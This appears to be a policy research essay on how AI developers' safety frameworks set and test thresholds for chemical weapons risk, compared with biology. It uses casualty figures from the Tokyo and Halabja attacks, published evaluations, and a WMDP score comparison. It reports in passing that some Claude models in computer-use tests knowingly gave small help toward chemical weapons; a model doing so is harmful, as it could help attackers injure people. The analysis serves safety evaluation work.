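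The figures come from direct requests in a conversation, and a model may behave differently when carrying out a task. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports on a February document in which Anthropic described new tests of its models operating a computer. In some of these tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards developing chemical weapons. Two months later, Opus 4.6 refused nearly 98% of Meta's chemical requests.

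Developers can therefore use much of the same system for biology and chemistry, but a safeguard that works for biology may not work for chemistry until someone has built and tested it for that purpose.

### The casualty record

Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo on March 20, 1995 is the worst terrorist attack with a chemical weapon. Japanese authorities count 14 deaths, the last in 2020, and about 6,300 injuries. Most of the injured recovered quickly, and hospitals treated only about 50 people as severely or critically ill.

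The worst chemical attack by a state on civilians took place on March 16, 1988, when Iraqi aircraft bombed the Kurdish town of Halabja. Human Rights Watch put the deaths at at least 3,200, based on victims' names, and other estimates run to about 5,000.

The table sets both attacks against the levels of harm that the frameworks and laws use:

| Level of harm | Tokyo, 1995 | Halabja, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
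| More than 50 killed or seriously injured (California and New York) | Reached, narrowly | Reached |
| More than 50 killed (OpenAI's legal framework) | Not reached | Reached |
| More than 3,000 casualties (Anthropic's chemical test scenarios) | Reached only if minor injuries count | Reached |
| Thousands killed or gravely injured (OpenAI's Preparedness Framework) | Not reached | Reached |
| Far beyond COVID-19 (Anthropic's CB-2 in February 2026; comparable to COVID-19 or worse since May) | Not reached | Not reached |

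The Halabja attack killed thousands, so chemical weapons can cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it. But Iraq had factories, stockpiles and an air force. The thresholds for known weapons concern people with a basic technical education, and the Tokyo attack is a much closer precedent for them. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the deaths and severe injuries in Tokyo were about a thirtieth of the number OpenAI's definition requires.

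But Aum's weapon was impure and its members released it crudely, so the toll reflects their incompetence as well as the limits of the method. A model that corrected their mistakes could have made the attack far deadlier, and current models are good at correcting mistakes. This is probably the best argument for keeping chemistry in a framework about catastrophes. It is hypothetical, however, and nobody has published an estimate of how many more people a better-advised group could have killed.

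Two of the four claims are also in tension. Knowledge is the main obstacle to a small chemical attack, but only a large one reaches the frameworks' levels of harm, and that requires a lot of closely watched material. Some attacks may be both limited mainly by knowledge and harmful enough, but the range is much narrower than in biology, where a small group with little material could in principle start an epidemic.

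Anthropic already tests for different levels of harm from biological and chemical weapons. For the Mythos Preview card, its experts explored biological scenarios significantly worse than COVID-19 and chemical scenarios worse than the worst known terrorist attacks, which Anthropic put at more than 3,000 casualties. If "casualties" means deaths, and COVID-19 caused at least 7 million, the standard for biology is more than 2,000 times higher. Separate standards are sensible for such different weapons, but they are hard to reconcile with a threshold like CB-2, which sets one level of harm for both.

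### Other ways to draw the line

A developer could track biology alone, as G42 and Magic do. The category would then match what most developers test, and readers wouldn't assume that a company had checked for chemical weapons when it hadn't. It would also match the most severe thresholds, which chemical weapons can hardly reach. But if a model could guide a novice through a chemical attack like the one in Tokyo, no threshold in the developer's framework would require safeguards, even though an attack of that size is large enough to count as a catastrophe under California's law. The developer might still refuse such requests under its ordinary rules for users, but it wouldn't have committed to testing whether the refusals work.

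Chemistry could instead have its own category, set at a lower level of harm, with tests written by chemists and filters designed for the subject. PropensityBench, which measures how often models choose risky actions when given simulated access to dangerous tools, already treats biosecurity and chemical security as separate domains, two of its four. Meta used PropensityBench on Muse Spark, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model* (2026). A separate category would take more work, though. Few people know both chemical weapons and AI testing, and a developer with limited staff might reasonably prefer to have them work on pandemics.

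The third option is to keep all four classes of weapon together. This matches the wording of the EU Code and the state laws, and Google DeepMind shows that a developer can account for scarce materials when it assesses a model instead of excluding whole classes of weapon beforehand. But a broad heading can hide how little a developer does on some of the risks it covers. The "CBRN evaluations" section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives about ten pages to biology results and a single page to chemical, radiological and nuclear risks combined. The Claude Opus 4.6 card has much the same layout.

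A separate threshold for chemistry is the best of these options, whether or not chemistry and biology share a heading. Chemical weapons are dangerous enough to test for, but they differ too much from biological weapons for the same level of harm to define both thresholds. A shared heading does little damage if the developer reports chemistry results separately. If it doesn't, readers can learn from the word "chemical" in the heading only that the developer has considered the subject.

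### How much chemistry developers test

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic summarised its tests in a table whose caption says they measure "chemical and biological weapons capabilities". The table has five rows:

- a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon
- conversations in which specialists tested the model's help with known biological weapons
- two long virology tasks
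- multiple-choice questions on virology with images
- four sets of questions on laboratory biology, such as reading figures and cloning DNA

These rows contain informative results about biology but none about chemistry. In the planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. That 2.53-fold improvement was slightly below the 2.8-fold threshold Anthropic had set. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic wrote that evaluations show Claude Opus 4.6 has "high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge", but the table gives no score to support the claim about chemistry.

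Anthropic's newer system cards include some chemistry testing. Two experts in defence against chemical weapons questioned Mythos Preview, compared with more than a dozen experts in biology. Anthropic reported that the chemists' findings "mirror those of our biology red teamers" and gave no separate score for chemistry.

With only two experts, the chemistry panel could not have met Anthropic's threshold on its own, even if both had given the model the top rating. Experts rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). Anthropic treats the ratings as a meaningful sign of CB-2 capability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, give a 4.

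In September, Anthropic had three chemists rate how helpful Mythos 5.1 was. Two rated it about as helpful as a knowledgeable expert (a 3), and the third gave it a 0. The model looks more helpful in chemistry than in biology if we compare the median ratings, which were 3 and 2, but the average chemistry rating was only 2. With three ratings so far apart, neither chemistry figure means much, and it would have been sensible to ask more chemists.

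All the automated weapons tests in that card concern biology. Anthropic also has an automated benchmark in organic chemistry, but it reports the results in the chapter on useful capabilities, not in its assessment of weapons risk. General skill in organic chemistry isn't the same as skill in making weapons, but the benchmark is no less relevant to weapons than some of the general biology tests that Anthropic has used as evidence about biological weapons.

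OpenAI publishes less about chemistry. Its capability tests for the biological and chemical category covered only biology from ChatGPT agent in July 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, in line with its policy of using biology as the indicator for both. The easiest chemistry scores to find for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from Meta, which tested those models to compare them with its own.

Google DeepMind had experts examine chemical scenarios for Gemini 3 Pro and reported minimal uplift. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested chemistry for longer than most developers. In May 2024, under its earlier name, it reported that several models answered more than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said the best models exceeded the institute's expert baseline on open-ended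 questions by up to 60%. Both headline findings combine chemistry with biology, and both measure scientific knowledge, which is necessary but not sufficient for making a weapon.

Meta has published the most detailed chemistry results of any developer. It wrote the 31 chemical and biological bottleneck tasks with Faculty, a British AI company, and outside specialists. An expert checked the scoring guide for each task. An answer counts as "possibly enabling" if it earns at least half the points on average, and "likely enabling" at 70%. Meta used a version of Muse Spark without most of its safety training and told every model to follow a policy that permitted the answers, because they all refused too often otherwise. It ran the tests on isolated computers without tools, so a model with internet access would probably do better.

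Muse Spark reached at least "possibly enabling" on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks. Meta used this result and the model's biology results to conclude that the model was high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. So at least one developer has let a chemistry test affect its decision.

But Meta didn't repeat the exercise in July. The report on Muse Spark 1.1 refers readers to the April results and gives one new chemistry score, 87.0% on the multiple-choice test WMDP-Chem. In April, Meta had written that leading models "have largely saturated" this kind of test, meaning that it no longer distinguishes well between them. Meta tested chemistry less thoroughly for Muse Spark 1.1, even though the model was more capable than its predecessor on several tests and more accessible, since outside developers could connect it to their own tools.

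### Whether biology scores predict chemistry scores

OpenAI uses biology as the indicator for both biological and chemical weapons, which assumes that models don't become dangerous in chemistry first. No developer appears to have published a study testing this assumption. Meta came closest to stating it when it wrote that the abilities in its biology tests were "likely to generalize" to chemical agents. Meta's two reports contain enough scores for a rough check.

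WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 questions in biology and 408 in chemistry. Experts who tried some of them got about 60% right. Meta gives both scores for seven models:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 89.0% | 87.0% |
| Muse Spark | 88.4% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (April) | 90.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.4% | 85.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.8% | 82.0% |
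| GPT-5.4 | 88.7% | 81.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.9% | 77.1% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.8, where 1 would mean that the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 that they have no linear relation. This figure depends heavily on Llama 4 Maverick, an older model that comes last in both columns, and drops to about 0.55 without it. Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 are nearly equal in biology but 4.6 points apart in chemistry.

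These figures are weak evidence. With 408 questions, a score of around 86% has a margin of error of a little over 3 points either way, so chance could produce several of the gaps. GPT-5.4 also refused 11.2% of the chemistry questions, which Meta left out before scoring. When all the scores are this close together, even two abilities that improve together will look only loosely related.

The models' scores differed much more on the bottleneck tasks. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models, and excluded some tasks for Model C because the model refused them. The table shows how many tasks each model answered at the "possibly enabling" level or above. Meta reports 53% for Muse Spark in biology in its text, but 50% (8 of 16) in its chart and summary table.

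| Model | Chemical tasks | Biological tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 10 of 15 | 8 of 16 |
| Open-weight Model A | 8 of 15 | 9 of 16 |
| Open-weight Model B | 0 of 15 | 4 of 16 |
| Open-weight Model C | 0 of 13 | 4 of 14 |

The results for the two weaker models are the best published support for OpenAI's approach. Both models could do about a quarter of the biological tasks and none of the chemical ones. If other models also gain biological capabilities before chemical ones, a developer that responds to a biology test with safeguards covering both fields will have them in place before chemistry becomes a problem.

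The results for the stronger models are less reassuring. Model A completed one more biological task than Muse Spark but two fewer chemical ones, so a developer that looked only at biology would have ranked them incorrectly for chemistry. Biology scores roughly doubled between the weaker and stronger models, while chemistry scores rose from zero to more than half. Chemical ability may appear later but grow faster. A developer that used biology as its indicator could then miss that a model near the threshold in biology was well past it in chemistry.

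This is limited evidence too. A difference of one or two tasks between models is small. Nobody matched the difficulty of the two sets, so 10 of 15 in chemistry may not be a better performance than 8 of 16 in biology. Several of the chemical synthesis tasks share a format, so a model good at one would probably be good at the others. Model A also marked all the answers, including its own, which it may have favoured. Meta says its experts sometimes disagreed about how to score a task and about what score would make a real difference to an attacker.

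On this evidence, biology scores are a fair guide to whether a model is broadly capable in chemistry, but a poor guide to how capable it is. Developers can therefore use them to trigger safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons at a cautious level of biology capability, but not to show that a model is still below a chemical threshold, because that requires knowing how capable the model is in chemistry.

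Meta could run a better check with its existing 31 tasks by testing more of its own models, including older ones, and publishing each model's biology and chemistry scores without revealing the questions. The comparison would need to include some models that are strong in one field and weak in the other, because a biology score alone would be misleading for those models.
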